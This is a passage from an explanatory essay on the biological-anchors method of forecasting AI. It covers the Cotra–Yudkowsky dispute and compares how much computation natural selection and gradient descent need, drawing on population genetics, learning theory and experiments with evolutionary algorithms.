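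These conditions suit a comparison between the computation of a running brain and that of a running AI. Evolution's cumulative total fits them much less well, as insects show. Cotra judged that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft*, used about as much computation when running as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had no idea what it meant to call them about equally impressive. DeepMind spent over a million dollars on training AlphaStar, which at Cotra's 2020 prices would buy about 10^23 FLOP. Evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first neurons to the first insects. At 10^25 FLOP/s, that is 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or 600,000 trillion times what the training money would buy.

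If the same ratio held for human abilities, engineers would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 was far below human level, so the ratio can't be constant. The comparison between AlphaStar and a bee is very loose, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Evolution's cumulative computation only about tripled between the first insects and modern humans, because the worms kept living and dying at the same rate whatever else was evolving. That total therefore doesn't track ability in the way Karnofsky's conditions require.

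Karnofsky also complained that much of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions Cotra never made. Yudkowsky writes as if Open Philanthropy had assumed that general AI would come from something like today's neural networks, but Cotra's report has a section on what happens if it doesn't. She reasons that by the time one known route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A new method would then bring the date forward without invalidating her argument. Karnofsky accepted that people might reasonably object to using evolution's total of 10^43 as a median. But he found it hard to see how the total could be irrelevant, since humans can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He suspected that the unnamed forecaster of 2006 had meant it as a soft upper bound.

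The complaint is fair about neural networks. But Cotra thought other distortions roughly cancelled the conservatism of her method, and she recommended reading the final probabilities as a rough central estimate. So Yudkowsky read her fairly when he attacked her dates as a median.

### Two paths through one space

One reader of Karnofsky's reply thought it missed the point. This reader took the argument to be that evolution and human research follow two paths through one space of possible designs, and that the paths may not even lead to the same region. The length of one path is evidence about the length of the other only if the two are connected somehow, and the forecaster has to show that they are. This fits the proverb Yudkowsky uses, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". If you don't know how a brain uses computation or how a future AI will, your guesses about the two shouldn't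 be strongly correlated.

Another reader thought the burden of proof should be on Yudkowsky instead. This reader argued that engineers have seen what evolution produced, and that AI research has borrowed from the brain, openly in DeepMind's case. A search that fully reverse-engineers the result of another search arrives at the same design, whatever route it takes. The first reader replied that reverse engineering is itself a very human way of working that relies heavily on insight.

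Reverse engineering the brain probably makes the evolution anchor less useful. If engineers end up with something brain-like, the computation a brain uses becomes a better guide to what their AI will use when it runs. But the more AI researchers learn from brains, the less their search has to resemble evolution's, because copying an existing design can avoid most of the computation needed to find it.

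There is still reason to expect the amounts of computation the two searches need to be correlated, because both depend on how hard the problem is. General intelligence might be rare among possible designs, or it might need very large brains that take a lot of computation to test. Either would increase the computation needed for both searches. If biologists recounted and found that evolution had needed only 10^30 FLOP, most people would lower their estimate for engineers at least a little, even though the two methods would be just as different as before.

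But evolution's total also depends on things unrelated to the problem's difficulty. If the soil had fed a hundred times as many worms, the total would have been up to 10^43 FLOP, and engineers would face the same task. The time evolution took should reflect difficulty better, but it couldn't have varied much. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so a search that has already succeeded here couldn't have run even ten times as long as the 600 million years it took. The correlation is therefore probably real but weak, which is close to what the proverb implies and makes evolution's total a poor point estimate.

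### A lock and the Moon

The two searches indisputably use computation differently, but it doesn't follow that the amounts they need are uncorrelated, or that one doesn't bound the other. The difference only makes the conversion factor, c, uncertain. If a forecaster gives c a lognormal distribution with a median of 10^5 and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, there is about a two-thirds chance that engineers will need between 10^31 and 10^41 FLOP. If Yudkowsky persuades the forecaster to double the standard deviation, that range widens to between 10^26 and 10^46 FLOP, but the forecast still depends on E.

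The wider spread also weakens the upper bound. The chance that engineers will need more than evolution's total rises from 16% to 31%. To restore Cotra's 90% confidence in the bound, the forecaster would need a median c of nearly 10^13. These figures assume that c could be far below 1, which depends on whether engineers could fall back on doing what evolution did.

A combination lock shows how a fallback works. A four-digit lock has 10,000 settings, so a thief who tries one every three seconds will open it within 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. A locksmith who feels for resistance in the wheels uses a completely different method and may need only a minute. The thief's eight hours are a poor estimate of her time, but they are still an upper bound on how long she needs, because she faces the same lock and can copy the thief's method.

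In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a case where the comparison fails. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Ships have been doubling in length about every 18 years, so he predicts spaceships in 2052. The Moon's size is neither an estimate of how big a spaceship has to be nor an upper bound on it. A hull 220 miles long (Alexander's deliberately rough figure for the Moon) would have stayed in the sea, because being that size doesn't get a ship into space.

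Evolution's total is an upper bound on the computation engineers would need if they could re-run natural selection with 10^41 FLOP. That bound fails if they would also need something that more computation can't supply, such as a suitable space of brain designs. The difference between evolution's method and engineering doesn't settle whether they could re-run it.

Some of Karnofsky's readers accepted that the computation needed for a full re-run of evolution would be an upper bound, but thought the bound useless because it is so far out of reach. At the efficiency of an H100, 10^41 FLOP would take about 7 × 10^28 joules, roughly 650 million years of the world's current electricity generation. One reader added that programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but savings of many orders of magnitude usually come from switching to a fundamentally different algorithm. In that reader's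 view, the computation used by the old algorithm is then of very little help in estimating what the new one needs.

Another reader disagreed and worked out how even a remote upper bound affects a forecast. Suppose all you know is that the requirement lies somewhere between today's largest training runs and the bound, and you spread your probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude gets 5% if the bound is 20 away and 2.5% if it is 40 away, so moving the bound from 20 to 40 halves the chance that the next tenfold increase in computation will be enough. Nobody's knowledge is that limited, and anyone with good evidence about neural networks should mostly use that. But the calculation shows how the bound could matter to somebody who starts out knowing almost nothing.

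### The argument in 2025 and 2026

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) returned to the dispute four years later. Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these views had controlled its funding. He invited people who knew better to correct him. His main example on timing was Cotra's 2020 median estimate, which put AI about thirty years away. In the comments he called his 2021 essay "clearly correct in retrospect" and summed it up as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if Cotra insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

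Several people disputed Yudkowsky's account. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* doubted that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's own, since in 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. Yudkowsky had also blamed the Oxford branch of the effective altruism movement. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, a commenter recalled asking staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 for their timelines and getting a median answer of 2034.

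Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, said that he had once changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that their intuitions came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky is right that a model this flexible can't establish a date by itself, but two people can still use it to find which parameter they disagree about.

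The most detailed defence of the method came in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter thought biological anchors were a bad way to predict timelines but better than the alternatives, and agreed that the argument was kind of crazy in an absolute sense. The commenter's main answer to Yudkowsky was that people had tried this style of reasoning in a few cases where the answer is known, and "it seems like it kinda sorta works". Those cases compare natural things with their artificial counterparts, in the hope that the gap between them is about the same size in every field. The commenter thought the current support for this, an eight-page document, was small and fragile. Better evidence would include a clear rule for choosing what to measure, more examples, and a check that the pattern also held in 1950 and 2000.

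The same commenter sketched a theory that might explain such a pattern. Evolution and human engineering optimise in very different ways, but both fall far short of the best possible results. Perhaps each can then be summarised by a single quantity, its "optimization power", which mostly determines how well it does in any sufficiently complicated field. Nothing else in the exchange comes as close to the connection that the two-paths reader wanted to see.

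The theory would only apply, though, to things that evolution selected for and engineers also tried to improve. The efficiency of a brain might qualify, because an animal whose brain needs less food can leave more offspring. The total computation used by the search doesn't, because an animal doesn't leave more offspring by reducing the computation evolution uses. So even if the theory is right, it supports only the anchors based on running a brain, not the evolution anchor.

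In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that Cotra's date was too late mainly because she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real rate was about 200%. This supports Yudkowsky's three-factor model, since the error was in the growth of knowledge. Yudkowsky had also expected AI researchers to find a new paradigm if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander says that no such shift has happened so far, because deep learning produced results sooner.

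None of this tests the comparison with evolution. Alexander found that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates, so Cotra's date would have been about equally wrong without the evolution anchor.

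## How natural selection and gradient descent search, and what a step costs

Part of the conversion factor, c, comes from how the two searches work. Natural selection and gradient descent, the method that trains almost all current AI models, both improve a design through many small changes. They differ in how much information guides each change, which explains much of the difference in how much computation they need.

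### One generation of worms

Each generation of the worm *C. elegans* begins with errors in copying DNA. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, about 300 in a lifetime. An egg carries fewer than one new mutation on average, compared with about 70 in a human child. Which DNA letters change doesn't depend on what would help the offspring. Each egg that survives develops into an adult of about a thousand cells, and any new mutation it carries usually has no visible effect.

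During the worm's life, its nerves perform the 10^10 FLOP that the evolution anchor counts. In a population of constant size, about one of the 300 eggs becomes a parent. If a mutation makes worms slightly better at finding bacteria to eat, its carriers leave slightly more offspring on average, and the mutation becomes more common.

The number of surviving offspring is the only feedback selection gets, and it doesn't show which part of the DNA made the difference or what change would have been better still. It also carries little information. Even if all 300 eggs of one worm survived while most of its neighbours left no offspring, the result would provide only about 8 bits (log2 300), where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

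Most useful mutations then disappear through genetic drift, which is random change in how common a gene variant is. A new mutation that raises a worm's expected offspring by 1% starts in one animal and is lost by chance about 98 times out of 100, so it has to arise about fifty times before it takes hold. It then takes roughly 2,800 generations to spread through a population of a million. Changing one letter of the species' DNA therefore takes 2.8 × 10^9 lives and 3 × 10^19 FLOP of nerve activity, though other mutations may be spreading through the same worms at the same time.

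### One step of gradient descent

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient comparison because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives both its size (405 billion parameters) and its training compute (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP).

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and, after each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next token. This takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then calculates the error, a single number that measures how far the predictions were from the real text.

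The program then runs the backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. The pass starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. An early parameter affects the error only through the later layers, so the program calculates the effect of those layers once and reuses it for every parameter before them. The backward pass takes about four FLOP per parameter per token, twice as much as the forward pass. Finally, the program moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.

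A step therefore computes 405 billion slopes using about three times as much computation as running the model once. Finding the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take 405 billion runs of the model.

For most of its training, Llama processed about 16 million tokens per step. Each of these steps took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about as much as the million worms used to change one letter. This comparison makes gradient descent look a little better than it is, because each step moves the parameters only slightly and Llama's training took about a million steps. The 405 billion slopes also aren't independent facts about the world. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token of text carries at most 17 bits and a whole batch carries at most 3 × 10^8 bits, which is still far more than 8.

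The backward pass is possible only because the error is a smooth function that the program has just calculated. Nobody has a formula for calculating a worm's number of offspring from its DNA. Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they train a robot or a game-playing program by trial and error, because the world or the game provides a score but not its slopes.

### A bowl with n parameters

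A simple example shows how the gap grows with the size of the design. Suppose that the error is the sum of the squares of n parameters:

error = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

The error surface is a round bowl with its lowest point where every parameter is zero. A mutation search changes all the parameters at random by small amounts and keeps the mutant if its error is lower. Ingo Rechenberg, who helped invent evolution strategies (programs that optimise by mutation and selection), calculated that with mutations of the best size, each trial reduces the distance to the bottom by an average fraction of about 0.2/n, where n is the number of parameters.

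The n appears because in a space with n dimensions, when n is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the downhill one. If the bottom is a distance d away, a mutation of length s typically moves the design only about s/√n up or down the slope. The rest of the movement is sideways, which takes the design about s²/(2d) further from the bottom. Large mutations therefore almost always make things worse. The best length is about 1.2 × d/√n, at which roughly 27% of mutants are improvements. With a million parameters, the best length is about 0.12% of the distance to the bottom, and the average gain per trial is 0.2 millionths of that distance.

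At this rate, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 11.4 × n trials. Suppose that gradient descent removes 10% of the remaining distance at each step. It then needs 22 steps, which cost as much as 66 trials, however many parameters there are. (On a perfectly round bowl, one step of the right length would reach the bottom, but real error surfaces are never that convenient.)

| Parameters | Trials by mutation | Gradient descent, in trials | Ratio |
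|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 110 | 66 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | about 11,000 | 66 | 170 |
| 1 million | about 11 million | 66 | 170,000 |
| 405 billion | about 5 trillion | 66 | 70 billion |

In a neural network, the cost of each trial also grows with n, so the total computation for the mutation search grows with n².

Better rules for choosing mutations can't help much on this surface. Halving the distance to the bottom in n dimensions shrinks the region that could contain the bottom by a factor of 2^n, which takes n bits of information. If each trial shows only whether a mutant is better or worse, it provides at most one bit, so the search needs at least n trials. Rechenberg's method is already close to that limit, at about 3.4 × n trials.

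Real surfaces often have long, narrow valleys, where gradient descent also needs many more steps. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, studied a method that picks a random direction, measures the error at two nearby points, and moves according to the difference. They showed that this method usually needs at most n times as many steps as gradient descent on any convex surface, meaning any bowl shape, however stretched or narrow. The theorem doesn't cover surfaces with several separate valleys, where both kinds of search can get stuck.

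### What narrows the gap in nature

Natural selection tests millions of mutants at once. This saves time, but the evolution anchor counts total computation, and a million trials take the same amount of computation whether they happen together or one after another. Large populations reduce the total only if they make each trial more productive, which depends largely on whether the animals mix their genes.

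Hans-Georg Beyer, a theorist of evolution strategies, analysed this for the round bowl. If a parent has a million mutant offspring and only the best one survives, the distance to the bottom shrinks by a fraction of about 12/n. A million trials therefore achieve only about as much as 60 trials of Rechenberg's one-at-a-time search. The gain can be much larger if the program averages the best quarter or so of the offspring, as a stand-in for sexual recombination. Averaging keeps the useful changes, which point the same way, and mostly cancels the sideways ones. If n is much larger than a million, the distance then shrinks by a fraction of about 200,000/n, which makes the million trials as productive as a million of Rechenberg's. Recombination therefore keeps a large population from wasting trials, but the number of trials needed still grows with n.

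The gap is also smaller when the error depends on only a few directions in the parameter space. If there are k such directions, the number of trials grows with k instead of n. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, tested for this in neural networks by restricting training to a small random slice of the parameter space. A handwritten-digit recognition network with 199,210 parameters reached 90% of its usual performance when training could move in only 750 directions. On the reasoning above, that would reduce mutation's disadvantage from a factor of about 200,000 to 750.

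Natural selection may have benefited from something similar, since it never had to set each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses separately. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, wrote in reply to CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) that evolution is mostly designing an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, of which perhaps a tenth show signs of selection. If the result for the bowl carries over, natural selection's inability to calculate slopes therefore accounts for a factor of at most about 3 × 10^8 in c, and possibly much less. It accounts for no part of c where engineers can't calculate slopes either.

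### How fast selection can store information

Biologists have also studied the speed of selection by asking how much information it can put into a genome in each generation. J. B. S. Haldane started this in 1957 with *The Cost of Natural Selection*. For a better version of a gene to replace the old one, carriers of the old version have to die or fail to breed. Haldane found that the total number of these losses depends mainly on how rare the new version was at the start and hardly at all on how strong selection is. He put the total at about 30 times the population size in a typical case. If a population loses 10% of each generation in this way, it replaces one gene about every 300 generations.

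The essay *Fruit of Preterition* expresses Haldane's cost as information. Establishing a gene version that starts at frequency p₀ takes −ln p₀ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a mutation that starts in one worm out of a million, this is 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. The formula measures how surprising the result would be without selection, because a mutation with no effect takes over a population with probability p₀. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it can hold only 2 bits, and most of the 20 bits are not stored in the genome.

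Motoo Kimura was one of the first to treat natural selection as a way of acquiring information about the environment, according to the short history in *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. In 1961 he estimated that selection stores about 0.29 bits per generation, or about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began roughly half a billion years ago. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden applied a similar limit to parts of an animal, arguing that any one part, such as the brain, gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation. From this he concluded that the genetic design of the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes.

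Yudkowsky made a related argument about mutation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Every generation adds errors to the genome, and selection can remove only so many of them. If selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation, it can protect about 10^8 letters, so the meaningful part of human DNA has to fit into 25 megabytes. An addendum reports that a simple computer simulation with sexual reproduction did not match this result. In a second version of the program, the information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held in general, the whole human genome could be meaningful.

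None of these limits rises with population size. This matters for the evolution anchor because, if the limits were correct, 10^21 worms would store information no faster than a few thousand, and engineers could get the same result from a far smaller population.

The physicist David MacKay challenged the limits in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). He found that a population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is about 10,000 bits.

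The difference comes from how the two processes create variation. Most mutations in a well-adapted animal are harmful, so a population that relies on them loses some fitness each generation, which selection must first restore. Shuffling the parents' genes makes offspring vary widely without lowering their average fitness. If each of G sites can be good or bad and half are good, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of about √G/2 among offspring, and breeding from the better half raises the average by about 0.4 × √G.

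MacKay's model assumes that the effects of all the sites add up. In real animals, the effect of one gene often depends on which others are present, and recombination can break up a combination that works. His rate therefore shows what recombination can achieve in favourable conditions, and we have no reason to think evolution sustained that rate for 600 million years.

A more general limit came from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define the information in a genome by how far selection has moved it from what mutation and drift would have produced alone. They then prove that

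information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures, in bits, how unequally the animals reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both of an animal's parents. The limit can be N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's.

The newer limit is so much higher because Kimura and Worden left out chance. When selection establishes a mutation in a single generation, by allowing only its carriers to breed, it stores one bit for each bit of inequality in reproduction, as the older limits imply. Weak selection spread over many sites can store up to N bits for the same amount of inequality, because it only has to bias outcomes that drift would otherwise decide. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 animals with 1,000 such sites maintained 88 bits of information, although their fitness hardly varied.

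For a species with human-like numbers (N at 10,000, k at 2 and C at 0.03), the limit is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

Large populations could therefore have been useful, but the N in these calculations is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. Geneticists estimate that this is in the tens of thousands for *C. elegans*, though far more of the worms are alive. So even under the more generous limit, most of the 10^21 nematodes probably did little to speed up the accumulation of information, and c should be larger as a result.

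### FLOP per stored bit

The human genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, two for each letter. If evolution used 10^41 FLOP, it used about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit. Llama 3.1 stores each of its 405 billion parameters in 16 bits, and its training took about 6 × 10^12 FLOP per bit. Both the genome and the model probably contain much less information than they have room for. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found in controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

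| What counts as stored | Bits | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, every letter | 6 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^31 |
| Human genome, Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes | 2 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Kimura's estimate of the gain since the Cambrian | 10^8 | 10^33 |
| Llama 3.1, 16 bits per parameter | 6.5 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^12 |
| Llama 3.1, 2 bits per parameter | 8 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 |

Evolution used between 10^17 and 10^21 times as much computation per bit as Llama's training did. This ratio can't serve as the conversion factor, because bits in a genome and bits in a model aren't interchangeable. If they were, human-level AI would have arrived by 2020, since filling a genome-sized file at Llama's 6 × 10^12 FLOP per bit would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

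The number of trials needed to find a bit of information depends on the feedback. For example, the one correct setting of a panel of 40 on-off switches contains 40 bits. If a meter shows how many switches are right, you can find the setting in about 40 trials by flipping one switch at a time. If a lamp lights up only when all 40 are right, finding it takes about 500 billion trials on average.

The bits also differ in what they do. A change to a gene that controls how brain cells connect can affect billions of neurons, while many of Llama's bits store facts, such as the names of rivers. In an AI system, the code that defines the network and its training most resembles such a gene, and it is tiny compared with the parameters. People wrote that code, and Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't include the computation their research took.

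Evolution's side of the division has problems too. Much of the human genome's useful content specifies the basic machinery of cells and is older than nerves, so the 10^41 FLOP didn't produce it. The genome also specifies livers and immune systems. And selection may have spent most of its time replacing information or protecting it from mutation. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the biologist George Williams argued that most species would have reached their maximum long ago, and saw no reason to believe that mammals are more complex than dinosaurs were. If he was right, the amount of information in a genome today is a poor measure of how much selection has had to do.

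### Theories that cover both searches

Several researchers have found that natural selection and machine learning fit into the same mathematics. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to explain how natural selection could produce complicated behaviour in a reasonable time. In his model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, such as when a cell should release an enzyme. The genome's performance is how well its rule agrees with the ideal one, averaged over the conditions the organism meets. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and selection keeps one that performs better, if there is one. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal with a population and a number of generations that grow only polynomially with the problem's size n, for example as n² or n³ rather than 2^n.

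Some useful rules pass this test. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, natural selection can find rules like "release the enzyme when conditions 3, 7 and 12 all hold". In *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008), Vitaly Feldman showed that evolution in Valiant's model can find exactly what a learning program could find if its only feedback were roughly how well each rule agrees with the right answers on average, with no data on individual cases. The worm's situation is similar, because the only feedback from its whole life is its number of offspring.

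Parity rules show how much harder a problem can be when a search can use only average scores. The answer under a parity rule depends on whether an odd number of the conditions in a hidden set are true. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, a guess that gets even one member of the set wrong matches the right answers exactly half the time, so average scores can't be used to tell which guesses are close. With 100 conditions there are 2^100 possible sets, or about 10^30, so a blind search could need about a tenth of the 10^31 lives implied by the evolution anchor. A student given the individual answers to slightly more than 100 cases could find the set by solving simultaneous equations, which takes about a million operations.

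Gradient descent usually does no better than natural selection here, because it typically averages its slopes over a large batch of cases, and for parity those averages are also almost flat. The student succeeds by using the structure of the problem. For some tasks, human insight could therefore make c astronomically large for reasons unrelated to gradients. We don't know whether building a general intelligence includes any such tasks.

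Valiant's theory can't supply a value for c. It separates problems that take polynomial time from those that take exponential time, so a search that needs n² trials and one that needs n^10 both count as feasible. For n = 1,000, the numbers of trials differ by 24 orders of magnitude, which is more than the total uncertainty in Cotra's estimate of training compute.

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) reports a closer match for sexual populations. It models each gene as a player in a game, with the gene's versions as the player's options and fitness as a payoff that all the players share. When selection is weak, the frequencies of the versions change just as they would if every player used a learning method called multiplicative weights. In this method, each option has a weight, which is multiplied after every round by slightly more than one if the option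 did well and slightly less than one if it did badly. For a version of a gene, the multiplier depends on the average fitness of the animals that carry it. Applying the multipliers on a computer takes a few operations per gene, but the average fitness is an input to the equation, and finding it takes a whole generation of lives.

The most general of these theories starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring resemble their parents, the change equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. For example, if three worms with trait values 1, 2 and 3 leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively, the average trait rises from 2 among the parents to 14/6, or about 2.33, among the offspring. Relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each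 unit of the trait, and the variance of the trait is 2/3. The covariance is the product of these two numbers, 1/3, which equals the change in the average.

Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a number, the step size. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to designs with many parameters:

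change in the parameters = M × f + b + ξ

Here f is the list of slopes, and M is a matrix that sets how far the design moves in each direction. The term b covers influences such as momentum, which carries earlier movement forward, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection, M describes how much the traits vary in the population and whether they vary together. In plain gradient descent, M is the step size. In Newton's method, M makes the steps longer in directions where the surface curves less.

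The formula shows one disadvantage of natural selection. A population can't move in a direction in which its members don't vary, however steep the slope, and strong selection uses up variation that mutation may take a long time to restore. A programmer, by contrast, can choose M freely. Frank gives the example of CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy that is designed to keep enough variation in its population to go on moving.

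But the formula leaves out how much computation it takes to find f. The three worms had to live out their lives to reveal one slope. With a million traits, working out every slope from the animals' offspring would take at least a million animals, while gradient descent would get them all from one forward and one backward pass. Frank describes his law as a notational way of dividing up change. The difference that matters for c is how each algorithm gathers information, which Frank says is the main way the algorithms covered by his law differ.

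In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), the Yale philosopher Daniel Grimmer calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". It can be used to classify the parts of an algorithm, but not to determine whether the algorithm faithfully simulates evolution. Grimmer recounts that Whitelam and colleagues had already connected mutation with gradient descent more directly in 2021. They showed that randomly mutating a network's parameters approximates gradient descent with added noise, which helps explain why mutation-based training has performed about as well as gradient descent in some tests. Grimmer objects that their rule for accepting mutations comes from physics and has no basis in population genetics.

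He starts from a large asexual population instead and divides it into small groups, each of which drifts at random. If this noise has a particular form, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the variation within a group changes, the groups add up to exactly the population he started with. Adding the noise to several standard training methods, including common forms of gradient descent, makes them valid simulations of an evolving population. Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, also needs a small change to its momentum term.

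A programmer can sometimes follow the path that a population would have taken without simulating every member. Doing this for the evolution of the brain would require a formula for fitness whose slopes a computer could calculate, and nobody has one.

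## What experiments with evolutionary algorithms show

It seems possible to measure the conversion factor, c, by giving an evolutionary algorithm and an engineered method the same task, running both until they reach the same standard, and dividing one amount of computation by the other. Researchers have run many comparisons of roughly this kind since 2017, usually to find a better training method. Their ratios range from less than 1 to about 20,000. Much of the variation depends on whether the engineered method can calculate gradients for the task, and on how much previous training had already achieved.

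### Games and handwritten digits

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari video games. Their program makes many copies of a network, slightly and randomly changes each copy's parameters, and runs each copy on the game. It then shifts the original network's parameters in the average direction of the changes, giving more weight to changes from copies that scored well.

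They compared this with A3C, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score). A3C tries moves and uses gradient descent to make successful ones more likely. With about the same total computation, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. To match A3C's scores, the evolution strategy needed three to ten times as much play, but it used about a third as much computation for each moment of play, partly because it had no backward pass. So c was between about 1 and 3.

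The evolution strategy did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, where it could be up to 1,000 times slower than ordinary gradient descent, according to OpenAI's blog post on the work. Gradient descent can calculate exact slopes for digit recognition but not for a game's score, so on games A3C also has to learn from random trials and loses most of that advantage.

Averaging the changes of a whole population is a way to estimate a slope, and natural selection does no such averaging. Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection more closely because they copy the best individuals with mutations and discard the rest. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a genetic algorithm to train networks of about four million parameters and got Atari scores competitive with reinforcement learning. But generating random networks and keeping the best one also beat established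 methods on a few games, so some of these games were easy tests.

### Evolving the design

Byrnes pointed out that natural selection mostly produced a brain that learns, and each animal then does its own learning. Programmers can copy this by using an evolutionary algorithm to design a network and gradient descent to set its parameters.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) used an evolutionary algorithm to design neural networks that classify images. The program kept a population of 100 designs. At each step it picked 25 at random, copied the best of them with one random change, trained the new network to measure how well it classified images, and removed the oldest design from the population. Testing 20,000 designs took 450 graphics processors (GPUs) about a week. A reinforcement learning search on the same hardware improved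 more slowly at first but reached about the same accuracy by the end.

That is 3,150 GPU-days. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reached similar accuracy in about 4, by representing the choice between designs as numbers that gradient descent could adjust. Its GPUs were faster, so the saving in operations was closer to 300-fold than 800-fold. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) needed only half a GPU-day without calculating gradients for the design. It let all the designs share one set of parameters, so a new design didn't have to learn everything from the beginning. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from people noticing that each trial could use less computation, rather than from gradients. Natural selection couldn't share learning between trials in this way, because every worm has to grow up separately.

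*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) went further and evolved the learning rule itself. Its programs started empty and were built up from 65 basic mathematical operations. Even for trivial tasks, good programs can be as rare as one in 10^12, but the search still found small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Its best program scored 84.1% at telling two kinds of small image apart, compared with 82.2% for a simple network designed by people. This resembles, on a small scale, how natural selection produced animals that learn, but people chose the operations, the tasks and the division of each program into setup, prediction and learning.

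### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested whether evolution strategies could work on networks with billions of parameters, which most researchers had for several years assumed they couldn't. The team used them for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The team tested seven language models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and used only 30 altered copies of a model per step.

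The evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and makes the better ones more likely, raised it by 21 points after the same number of training examples. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with less than 20% of the examples, which would put c below 0.2.

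Later comparisons are less favourable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared the same evolution strategy code with a different implementation of GRPO and found that GRPO did slightly better. On a set of school maths problems, for example, one model got 80.4% with GRPO and 77.4% with the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy's large win on Countdown may have depended on how well Qiu and colleagues had set up GRPO.

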